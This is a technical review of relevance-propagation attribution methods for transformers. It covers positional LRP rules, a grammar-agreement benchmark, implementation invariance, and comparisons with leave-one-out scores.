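The same words in a different order can mean something else, so a transformer needs information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that all earlier versions of LRP for transformers overlook this information and therefore lose part of the relevance. They propose rules that assign relevance to positions as well as to words. The new rules outperform AttnLRP in most of the paper's tests, but it is doubtful that accounting for position is the reason.

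### How position enters a transformer

Attention has no built-in sense of order. If nothing marked the positions, shuffling the earlier tokens would leave a head's output unchanged. The original transformer solved this by adding a positional vector to each token's embedding before the first layer:

$$z_i = E_i + P_i$$

The vector $P_i$ either comes from training or follows a fixed pattern of sines and cosines. *CRoPE* (2026) gives the resulting match between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$:

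$$(x_m + p_m)^\top W_q^\top W_k\,(x_n + p_n)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, which match word with word, word with place, place with word, and place with place.

LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and many other language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. RoPE leaves the embeddings alone. In every attention layer, it splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose that one pair turns by $\omega$ per position, and that the query at position $j$ and the key at position $i$ point at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before rotation. Their dot product becomes

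$$|q||k|\cos\big(\alpha - \beta + (j-i)\,\omega\big)$$

Only the distance $j - i$ appears in it. Moving both tokens 100 places along changes nothing.

A third method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

### What the older rules do with position

The loss of relevance is easiest to show when the positional vector is added to the word embedding. Suppose one coordinate of $z_i$ is 4, with 3 from the embedding and 1 from the positional vector, and its relevance is also 4. The epsilon rule then assigns 3 to the word and 1 to the position. Counting only the word's share loses 1 of the 4 units, which breaks conservation, as the first lemma in *Revisiting LRP* states. The missing share can be large. Bakish and colleagues found that position received between 9 and 22 percent of the relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier.

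An attribution can also stop at the sum $z_i$, in which case no relevance is lost. Ali and colleagues did this when they tested conservation, taking the "positionally encoded embedding vectors" as the inputs. Their scores combine the relevance of a word with that of its position, so the new rule separates the two rather than recovering lost relevance.

RoPE's rotation does not lose relevance either. The older rules treat it as a fixed linear map, so all the relevance of a rotated query or key passes to the original query or key. This remains common practice. For example, *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (November 2026) uses AttnLRP with the ordinary gradient for every operation that has no special rule. The complaint about lost relevance applies best to ALiBi, which adds a constant penalty to the attention score. Under the epsilon rule, this penalty absorbs relevance like a bias,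 and no token receives that share.

### The positional rules

Bakish and colleagues redefine the model's input as a set of pairs. Each pair contains a token's embedding and its positional information, with a separate entry for every layer that uses position. Relevance can stop at any of these entries, which they call sinks.

For added vectors, the rule is the proportional split from the example:

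$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

For RoPE, they treat the rotation matrix as a second input to the product and apply AttnLRP's equal split. In layer $k$, the position of token $i$ receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key:

$$R(P_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{Q}_{i,k}) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde{K}_{i,k})$$

The other halves continue backward through the query and the key.

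For ALiBi, the rule first splits an attention score's relevance between the dot product and the penalty. It then divides the penalty's share between the two positions by treating the distance $i - j$ as the sum of $i$ and $-j$, so the result depends on where the counting starts. A penalty with a relevance of 1 gives 2 and −1 to positions 2 and 1, but 1,001 and −1,000 to positions 1,001 and 1,000, although the distance and the penalty are the same. The published formula also drops the minus sign, so the last two shares would sum to 2,001 instead of 1. None of the experiments used a model with ALiBi.

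The last step returns positional relevance to the tokens. A token's final score adds up the positive relevances of its embedding's coordinates and of its positional entries in all layers:

$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_{i,d})^+ + \sum_k\sum_d R(P_{i,k,d})^+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Suppose the embedding contributes 3 to a coordinate, the positional vector contributes −2, and the total of 1 has a relevance of 1. Their shares of that relevance are 3 and −2, but the final score keeps only the 3. These scores therefore don't conserve relevance, even if every earlier rule does, and they can't show that a token counted against the prediction.

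### What the other two lemmas prove

According to the second lemma, the new rules conserve relevance in models that encode position inside attention. The proof relies on the assumption that standard LRP already conserves relevance in these models. Splitting one share into two then leaves the total unchanged. The lemma therefore shows only that the new rules preserve conservation where it already holds. The assumption fails for AttnLRP, on which the new rules build, because its softmax rule does not conserve relevance, as Arras and colleagues point out.

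The third lemma states that the older rules are unfaithful when a task depends on position. The proof uses one attention layer with ALiBi and two tokens. The query, key and value weights are zero, so the words have no effect and every value vector equals a bias $b$. The second position gives a weight of 1 to the first token and 0 to itself, so its output is $b$. The older rules assign zero relevance to both tokens, which Bakish and colleagues consider unfaithful because it hides the role of position.

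However, the example omits softmax, which makes the attention weights at each position sum to one. Since every value is $b$, the output with softmax would be $b$ at both positions regardless of the penalty, and so would not depend on position. Even without softmax, replacing either word with any other leaves the output unchanged, so zero is the correct score for the words and is wrong only for their positions.

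A better example would have values that depend on the words and a penalty that determines which word the head copies. The older rules would then credit the copied word through its value vector, but they would not show that the head copied it because of its position. This gap is much narrower than the lemma suggests.

### Adding and pruning tokens

The experiments use two tests from Ali and colleagues. The adding test, which they used to evaluate CP-LRP, replaces every token with the placeholder "UNK" and then restores the tokens, most relevant first. Its score is the area under the activation curve (AUAC), which is the average probability of the correct class, so higher is better. The pruning test starts with the full text and replaces tokens with the placeholder, beginning with those whose relevance has the smallest absolute value. Its score, AU-MSE, is the average squared difference between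 the logits for the altered text and those for the full text, so lower is better.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) applied the tests to Mamba, a language model without standard attention layers. Bakish and colleagues used the same settings but reported both measures for both tests. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2-7B, a quantized version of it and the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA to classify IMDB movie reviews. They also tested LLaMA 3-8B, without fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions and on predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. In the table, "Position only" means that tokens were ranked by their positional relevance alone.

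| Model and task | Method | AUAC, adding | AU-MSE, adding | AUAC, pruning | AU-MSE, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| | Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| | Combined | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.065 | 0.792 | 4.030 |
| | Position only | 0.788 | 3.918 | 0.788 | 3.947 |
| | Combined | 0.806 | 4.915 | 0.805 | 4.082 |
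| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.399 | 0.354 | 68.856 |
| | Position only | 0.374 | 61.014 | 0.364 | 63.141 |
| | Combined | 0.377 | 61.285 | 0.368 | 63.424 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, Wikipedia | AttnLRP | 0.559 | 41.704 | 0.559 | 42.003 |
| | Position only | 0.557 | 40.538 | 0.556 | 40.800 |
| | Combined | 0.562 | 40.474 | 0.561 | 40.735 |

The combined method beats AttnLRP on every measure except the pruning error for Tiny-LLaMA, but most of the gains are small. On Wikipedia text, AUAC rises by about half a percent and the error falls by 3 percent. Bakish and colleagues suggest that shifts in relevance matter less in long texts. They also report a 51 percent improvement on Tiny-LLaMA with the position-only version, while the combined method reduces the error by 39 percent.

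Even the 39 percent is probably weak evidence about position. It comes from the squared error in the adding test, which penalizes attributions for getting signs right. If a method correctly separates the evidence for a class from the evidence against it, the adding test restores all the favorable evidence first. The logit then overshoots its original value, and the squared error grows. AttnLRP's scores have signs, whereas the positional scores are never negative. In the pruning test, which ignores signs, AttnLRP's error on Tiny-LLaMA is 4.030 instead of 8.065, and the combined method's advantage disappears. On LLaMA 2-7B, its advantage shrinks from 14.5 percent in the adding test to 3.4 percent in the pruning test.

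Results on images are mixed too. When Bakish and colleagues masked the least relevant parts of an image first, the new scores kept DeiT's accuracy higher than AttnLRP's did at all three model sizes. The new scores did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons when the most relevant parts were masked first. The positional heatmaps tend to cover whole objects, whereas AttnLRP's concentrate on a few patches. Covering whole objects makes the heatmaps look more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful to the model.

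### Whether the gains come from position

Ranking tokens by positional relevance alone works about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that position carries a significant part of the signal. But for RoPE, the positional relevance is half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, with no separate measurement of what the rotation did. At position zero, where common implementations start counting, the rotation angle is zero and the query is unchanged, yet the rule still assigns half of the query's relevance to position.

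You et al. trace the underlying weakness to AttnLRP's rules for products, which can give different scores to two implementations of the same function. For example, the rotation receives no relevance if the programmer treats it as a fixed matrix, but half if it is treated as an input.

The gains could instead come from how the method collects relevance. AttnLRP traces relevance back to the embeddings, whereas the positional entries absorb some of it at every layer and assign it to the token at that position. By layer 20, the hidden state at a period may contain information about the whole sentence before it. AttnLRP can trace that information back to the words it came from, but relevance that stops at a positional entry is assigned to the period.

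An ablation on LLaMA 2-7B supports this explanation. Bakish and colleagues removed the mechanism that collects positive relevance separately in each layer. Without it, the method's AUAC in the adding test fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and the method also did worse than AttnLRP on both pruning measures. Bakish and colleagues do not report a control that collects query and key relevance in the same way without attributing any of it to position, which would be useful.

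The tests also never change a token's position, because replacing a word with a placeholder leaves its place in the sequence occupied. *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026) tests position more directly by doubling RoPE's base frequency in one layer at a time and measuring how much the model's loss changes. In a 32-layer model, the ten layers where this changed the loss most were the first ten. If positional relevance is faithful, it should be concentrated in those layers too.

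### Reading positional relevance on a heatmap

Whether a position's relevance should be added to that of the word there depends on how the model used the position. In the prompt "The colors are red, green, blue. The third color is", the answer is "blue" because it comes third. Replacing "blue" with another color should change the answer, and so should swapping it with "green". The answer depends on both the word and its position, so adding their relevances does no harm. But suppose a classifier has learned to label any review of more than 200 tokens as positive. Its output depends on the review's length, not its words, so crediting positional relevance to the words would highlight words that the model ignored.

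With RoPE, the rotation affects attention only through the distance between two tokens. The positional relevance of a token at position 7 therefore concerns its links to other tokens rather than position 7 itself, and a heatmap with one score per token can't show which tokens those are.

A heatmap should therefore show the relevance of a word and of its position separately. If it shows only their sum, a high score may mean that the model used the word, its position or both. Replacing the word without changing its position tests whether the model used the word, and moving the word tests whether it used the position.

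Even without positional rules, a high score at a particular position may come from the attribution method. The PyPI page for LXT, the AttnLRP software, lists the Qwen 3 models with the note "Attribution skewed toward first token". *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes a way to check for such skew by putting three sentences in all six possible orders and recording the position of the highest-scoring one. If the scores follow the content, each position should have the top score equally often. Positional rules make this check harder to interpret, because a skew toward one position could then reflect the model's real use of position.

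## A grammar test with known answers

Unlike perturbation tests, a test based on grammar can check an attribution without altering the prompt. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" rather than "is" because "keys" is plural, so a good attribution should point to "keys". Arras and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in February 2025. They found that the best method on one family of models did poorly on another, and they could not explain why.

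### Building the benchmark

The benchmark uses Wikipedia sentences from a collection that Yoav Goldberg released in 2019. Arras and colleagues describe each sentence as having a present-tense verb and one to four distractors between the subject and the verb. Distractors are nouns of the opposite grammatical number from the subject, like "cabinet". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would usually get these sentences wrong.

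Arras and colleagues used spaCy, an automatic parser, to find the subject of each verb. They dropped about 1,200 of the 29,985 sentences, mostly because the parser didn't find an ordinary subject. They also dropped a few that didn't suit a particular model's tokenizer, leaving about 28,500 for each model family. The subject is a single token in 85 to 97 percent of them.

The six models are two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, with between 110 million and 3 billion parameters. BERT fills in a masked word using the rest of the sentence, while the others use only the words before the verb. All six choose the correct form in 92 to 97 percent of the sentences, and Arras and colleagues score attributions only for those sentences.

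The attributed quantity is the logit of the chosen verb form minus the logit of the other form. A word that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally doesn't change this difference, so the difference should reflect grammatical number.

### Four ways to score a heatmap

Suppose an attribution gives "The" 0.2, "keys" 1.5, "to" 0.1, "the" −0.1 and "cabinet" −0.7. The benchmark's four metrics compare these scores with the label, which marks only "keys":

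| Metric | What it measures | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether a subject token is among the two highest-scoring tokens | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | One divided by the rank of the highest-scoring subject token | 1 |
| Relevance mass | Share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject | 0.83 |
| Per-token accuracy | Share of tokens with the right sign: positive on the subject, zero or negative elsewhere | 0.60 |

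The last metric turned out to be bad. Random scores get 0.50 on it. Gradient times input, whose heatmaps look very noisy, came first on all six models with 0.50 to 0.61, while every version of LRP scored below 0.45. The metric counts any positive score on "to" as a full error, however small. It also assumes that no word outside the subject can support the correct form, which Arras and colleagues conclude is unsuitable.

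A heatmap with no information would have had the highest per-token accuracy. One baseline uses the size of the gradient, which is always positive, so it in effect marks every token as part of the subject. Its accuracy therefore equals the subject's average share of the tokens, which is 0.13 on Llama. Giving every token a score of zero would mark none of them as part of the subject and have an accuracy of 0.87, far above any real method.

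### ALTI-Logit

The main alternative to LRP in the benchmark is ALTI-Logit, which *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* introduced. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention block and one for each feed-forward block. ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights and normalization denominators fixed, as CP-LRP does, and splits each attention term among the positions the block attends to.

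By the later layers, however, the hidden state at a position contains information from many tokens. ALTI-Logit estimates this mixture with a matrix $M$, whose entry $M^{(l-1)}_{js}$ is the share of token $s$ in the hidden state at position $j$ entering layer $l$. If $\Delta^{(l)}_j$ is what that position adds to the logit through attention in layer $l$, token $s$ receives

$$R_s = \sum_l \sum_j M^{(l-1)}_{js}\,\Delta^{(l)}_j$$

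In the paper's example, two hidden states add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

The shares in $M$ do not depend on which word the model is predicting. If "cabinet" makes up half of a hidden state, it gets half the credit for whatever that state contributes, even if the useful half came from "keys". LRP instead assigns credit through the coordinates that affected the logit.

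The two methods also treat feed-forward blocks differently. ALTI-Logit measures what each block adds to the logit at the final position but doesn't attribute it to any token. LRP passes this relevance back through the block, and then through attention to the tokens. This matters for grammar because *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* found a neuron in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small that promotes singular verbs after singular subjects. ALTI-Logit doesn't trace this neuron's contribution back to the subject that activated it.

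A later method, from *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, combines parts of both. It traces the logit back through the feed-forward blocks but stops at the first position from which attention reads a value. This avoids estimating a mixture, but it assigns the score to a position rather than to the word that originally supplied the information.

### The best method changes with the model

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if a subject token always ranked first. BERT has no ALTI-Logit scores because it normalizes after each block instead of before it, and handling that would have required redesigning the method.

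| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CP-LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Gradient size | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
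| Random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On Llama, AttnLRP is clearly the best method and ALTI-Logit is well behind. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit is the best and AttnLRP is the worst of the three decomposition methods. Both patterns hold at both model sizes, so they are unlikely to be noise. ALTI-Logit's lead on GPT-2 doesn't extend to the relevance-mass metric, where CP-LRP puts slightly more of its positive relevance on the subject. Even AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B puts only 39 percent of its positive relevance on the subject.

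Arras and colleagues find the reversal puzzling because the architectures share most of their components. GPT-2 lacks the gates that accounted for about half of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP on LLaMA 2. But BERT also lacks them, and AttnLRP still beats CP-LRP on BERT.

Another possible explanation is the special token that marks the beginning of the text in Llama's input. In Arras and colleagues' example heatmaps, ALTI-Logit gives this token high relevance. If the token ranks first, the subject can rank second at best, for a reciprocal rank of at most 0.5. GPT-2's input normally has no such token, so this could explain much of ALTI-Logit's drop on Llama. Rescoring the heatmaps without the token would test this explanation, but it would not explain why the two versions of LRP also switch order.

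### Whether the subject is the right answer

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* used sentences from the same source for an earlier benchmark, but Arras and colleagues found that its labels were wrong because it labeled the first subject in each sentence. In "The guard says that the keys to the cabinet are", it would label "guard" instead of "keys", the subject of "are". The earlier paper reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, whereas Arras and colleagues got 0.81.

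The new labels may also contain errors, since the parser makes mistakes. Arras and colleagues print heatmaps for the five sentences with the largest logit differences on Llama-3.2-1B. In all five, the labeled subject comes directly before the verb, with no distractor between them, so a method biased toward the last token would do well. The benchmark has no baseline that always picks the last token, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

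Even a correct label shows only which word the verb should depend on, and a model may use other words too. In "Many keys to the cabinet are", a model could use "many" as a sign of the plural, and a faithful attribution would then score lower for marking that word as relevant. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* dropped two sets of test sentences for this reason, but Arras and colleagues' filters don't remove such cases. The models' errors also suggest that they may not follow a general rule for agreement. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that language models may rely on more specific patterns or surface-level heuristics. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found large differences between models on sentences with distractors.

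The benchmark therefore lies between a test of plausibility and one of faithfulness. It is better than asking people whether a heatmap looks sensible, because the model got the verb right despite the distractors and so must have used something that tracks the subject's number. But if GPT-2 relies more on other words than Llama does, a faithful method should score lower on GPT-2. AttnLRP could then be more accurate on GPT-2 than ALTI-Logit despite its lower score (0.63 against 0.81), and the benchmark cannot show whether it is.

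Activation patching can help because it measures what the model uses. It replaces an internal activation from one prompt with the corresponding one from another and records the change in the output. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) patched the hidden state at the subject noun in early layers, and the predicted verb switched to match the new number. This supports the label, at least for the sentences and model in that experiment. By the middle layers, information from the subject had also reached later words, so a method that stops tracing at those layers could credit the wrong token.

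Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used patching to test LRP itself. To predict the effect of patching an activation, they multiplied the change in the activation by a coefficient from LRP, which is the activation's relevance divided by its value. The models' main task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the park. Anna gave a book to" with the right name. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the predictions had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for predictions from ordinary gradients.

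They also used RelP to find the internal features that Pythia, a 70-million-parameter model, needs for subject-verb agreement. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, and the selected features were about as good as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement with a parser, because the test measures how well the model works with only the selected features active. However, RelP holds the attention weights fixed, and the paper doesn't compare this with AttnLRP's rules, so the result doesn't show which version of LRP to use. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which uses RelP to find neurons involved in agreement, treats the scores only as a "hypothesis generator".

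### Choosing the rules for each model

If the best rules depend on the model, one can test several sets and keep the best. Jafari, Lazard and colleagues did this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (November 2026) for models that read the gene activity of individual cells. Two of the models, Pythia and Gemma 2, are ordinary language models further trained to read a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active. The third, scGPT, is a transformer built for cell data. A linear classifier on top of each model predicts the cell type.

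The study compared attribution methods by the area between the two perturbation curves, with genes in place of words:

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma 2 2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

The study therefore used fixed attention weights for Gemma 2 and AttnLRP's rules for the other two. Compared with the grammar results, these choices show that similar architectures do not always favor the same rule. Gemma 2 has gated feed-forward blocks and rotary positions, like Llama, but CP-LRP did better on it. Like GPT-2, Pythia has feed-forward blocks without gates, but AttnLRP did better there. The tasks and tests also differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it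 risky to pick a rule because it worked on a similar architecture.

The gaps between the two versions of LRP are also much smaller here, between 4 and 15 percent, and the comparison has no error bars. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) likewise found only a marginal difference between them on 60 errors by language models. In a fourth model, which predicts how cells respond to changes in a gene, Jafari and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with fixed weights in one component. The correlation between the two resulting gene rankings was 0.999 or 0.946, depending on which cells' genes they ranked.

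The cell study also had an answer key, the genes that biologists already use to identify each cell type, but used it only after choosing the rules by perturbation. Choosing the rules that best matched these genes would have favored rules that made the models look biologically sensible, so the match would not have been evidence that the models used those genes. Similarly, a researcher who picks AttnLRP for Llama because it highlights subjects can't then cite its heatmaps as evidence that Llama relies on subjects.

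## Comparing relevance with the effect of removing a token

Researchers can check LRP scores against leave-one-out scores, which require no parser or list of correct answers. A November 2025 paper by You et al. made this comparison and found two weaknesses in AttnLRP. Its scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies the same numbers, and on one of two datasets they agree with leave-one-out much less than CP-LRP's scores do. But leave-one-out is a doubtful standard, because LRP performs better on perturbation curves.

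### One product, two sets of scores

The function $y = x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 at the input (2, 3, 4). A program can compute it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ gets 12, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each because they share the 12 assigned to their product. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

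| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero, however the program groups the factors.

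AttnLRP here lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, an attribution method should give them the same scores. Gradients have this property because of the chain rule, which makes the slope of the output with respect to an input the same whatever intermediate steps the program takes, and integrated gradients inherit it. LRP replaces slopes with other ratios, which do not combine in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could arrive at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and that the attributions would then differ for no good reason.

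A region's relevance can be very different from the effect of removing it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) takes an image classifier in which some regions of the image are disconnected from the output and adds a layer to it. Two new neurons collect the activations from those regions with opposite signs, and their contributions cancel in the next layer, so the classifier computes the same function as before. But a version of LRP that propagates relevance only through positive contributions assigns most of the relevance to the disconnected regions. The epsilon rule would avoid this failure because it propagates relevance through both neurons, and their relevances cancel too.

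If faithfulness concerns how a model reaches its output, two networks that work differently can deserve different explanations. That is a reasonable defense of scores for hidden neurons, which another network might not have. But it doesn't justify the scores in the product example, because nothing about the function makes $x_3$ twice as important as $x_1$, and the grouping is only a programmer's choice.

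For attention, how the matrix products are grouped changes how relevance is split between the attending position and the positions it attends to. Linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, leaves out softmax, so a head computes $QK^\top V$. If this is computed as $(QK^\top)V$, the values get half the relevance and the queries and keys get a quarter each. If it is computed as $Q(K^\top V)$, the queries get half and the keys and values get a quarter each. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which rules out this regrouping. You et al. suspect that ordinary attention has related problems, but their example doesn't prove it.

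### Two equivalent networks

To see how much the grouping matters in practice, You and colleagues built two small linear-attention networks that recognize handwritten digits. The networks share weights and differ only in how they group the product. Each reads a 14-by-14-pixel image as a sequence of 196 inputs and classifies about 85 percent of the digits correctly.

The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave both networks identical scores. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out, so neither grouping captured the effect of removing a token. Integrated gradients had a lower correlation with leave-one-out, −0.37, despite giving both networks the same scores.

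The grouping therefore changes the scores noticeably, but it can't be the main reason they disagree with leave-one-out. If it were, the scores for at least one of the two networks should have agreed well with leave-one-out.

### Leave-one-out on BERT

The comparison that matters more for language models used the 12-layer BERT-base, fine-tuned to classify movie reviews from SST, which contains short excerpts, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews. You et al. removed one token at a time by masking it, so that no other token could attend to it, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They also computed the gap between the two perturbation curves, $\Delta A$.

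| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, $\Delta A$ | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, $\Delta A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, freezing the attention weights more than doubles the correlation. On IMDB it makes almost no difference. You and colleagues suggest this may be because longer texts have more correlated features. Even 0.52 is a modest correlation, too low for LRP to serve as a faster substitute for leave-one-out.

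They then switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in some layers at a time. These are some of the resulting correlations with leave-one-out:

| Layers with frozen attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. This fits the SST results well, since freezing layers 7 to 12 works slightly better than freezing all of them. It fits the IMDB results poorly, because freezing the last two layers lowers the correlation, and the best results come from freezing the early and middle layers while keeping AttnLRP in the last few. A mixture of rules tuned on one dataset would not be best for the other.

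### Two suggested causes in softmax

You et al. propose two reasons why sending relevance through softmax might cause errors. One is that softmax returns equal, non-zero weights when all attention scores are equal. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even if removing any of them would change almost nothing. This argument describes one of the older adaptations of LRP, not AttnLRP's softmax rule, which gives equal attention scores relevances that sum to zero.

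The other proposed cause, linearization, is more convincing. The softmax rule relies on slopes at the current input, while removing a token is a large change. A single attention head shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose a head reads from two positions with values of 1 and 3, and both attention scores are 10. The weights are then 0.5 each, and the output is 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, AttnLRP assigns the attention scores relevances of −2.5 and 2.5, both larger in magnitude than the output. If both attention scores were 1, the weights and output would be the same, but the relevances would be −0.25 and 0.25.

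Masking the position with the smaller value raises the output from 2 to 3, so its leave-one-out score is −1. AttnLRP's softmax rule gives this position the correct sign but not a reliable magnitude. CP-LRP, which ignores softmax, gives it 0.5. This is the worse error in this head because the sign is wrong. CP-LRP may still agree better with leave-one-out across a whole network if a few oversized relevances from AttnLRP outweigh the rest.

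The BERT experiment can't confirm this explanation because switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP both bypasses softmax and stops halving the relevance of the values. You et al. acknowledge that the comparison reflects both changes. An experiment that halves the values' relevance and discards the other half would separate the two effects.

### Whether leave-one-out is the right standard

Some of the disagreement may come from the way You and colleagues measured it. BERT's attention mask normally hides padding at the end of a text, so hiding a token in the middle of a sentence gives the model an unusual input, which they list as a limitation. They also normalize each set of scores to sum to one. If they divide by the total, a negative total reverses the sign of every score, and therefore the sign of the correlation. This could lower the average correlation for any method whose totals are sometimes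 negative.

The results also give little reason to think that invariance leads to agreement with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients are invariant, but their correlation with leave-one-out is about zero on both datasets. CP-LRP agrees best but is not invariant, because in a product on its own it would give all the relevance to whichever factor the programmer didn't treat as a constant.

A bigger problem is that leave-one-out does poorly on perturbation curves. On SST, its $\Delta A$ of 0.78 is slightly below AttnLRP's 0.83. This gap means little by itself because the measure is unstable on SST. Replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's in layer 1 alone raises $\Delta A$ from 0.79 to 0.98, although the correlation with leave-one-out stays at 0.52. The gap on IMDB is much harder to dismiss, since both versions of LRP score more than twice as high as leave-one-out. Part of that gap may come from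 the procedure, because You and colleagues removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 but computed leave-one-out for single tokens.

Redundancy is probably another part of the explanation. If a review calls a film "wonderful" in five places, deleting one "wonderful" may hardly change the output, so leave-one-out gives each a low score, whereas computing a perturbation curve eventually involves removing all five.

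In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe how attention can make tokens look unimportant when they are removed one at a time. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both are masked. The paper compares this to computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which two soldiers fire and either shot would kill the prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time wrongly suggests that neither shot matters.

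When two positions are interchangeable, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. With an output relevance of 1, CP-LRP gives each position's value 0.5, and AttnLRP gives each value 0.25. AttnLRP gives the attention scores zero relevance because its softmax rule relies on slopes that vanish in this case. Unlike leave-one-out, both versions of LRP credit the positions that supplied the output.

Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts also depend on their thresholds for how similar two positions must be. Their method, GIM, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass so that the slopes don't vanish. It also freezes the normalization denominators and halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does.

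Tests of GIM suggest that softmax matters less than the BERT results imply. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output drops after the highest-ranked tokens are removed. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2-1B, GIM scored 0.69. Restoring the ordinary softmax gradient, which AttnLRP uses, lowered the score only to 0.68. Without the halving it fell to 0.45, and without the frozen denominators to 0.36. AttnLRP beat integrated gradients on comprehensiveness in 29 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, so it did well when several tokens were removed at once.

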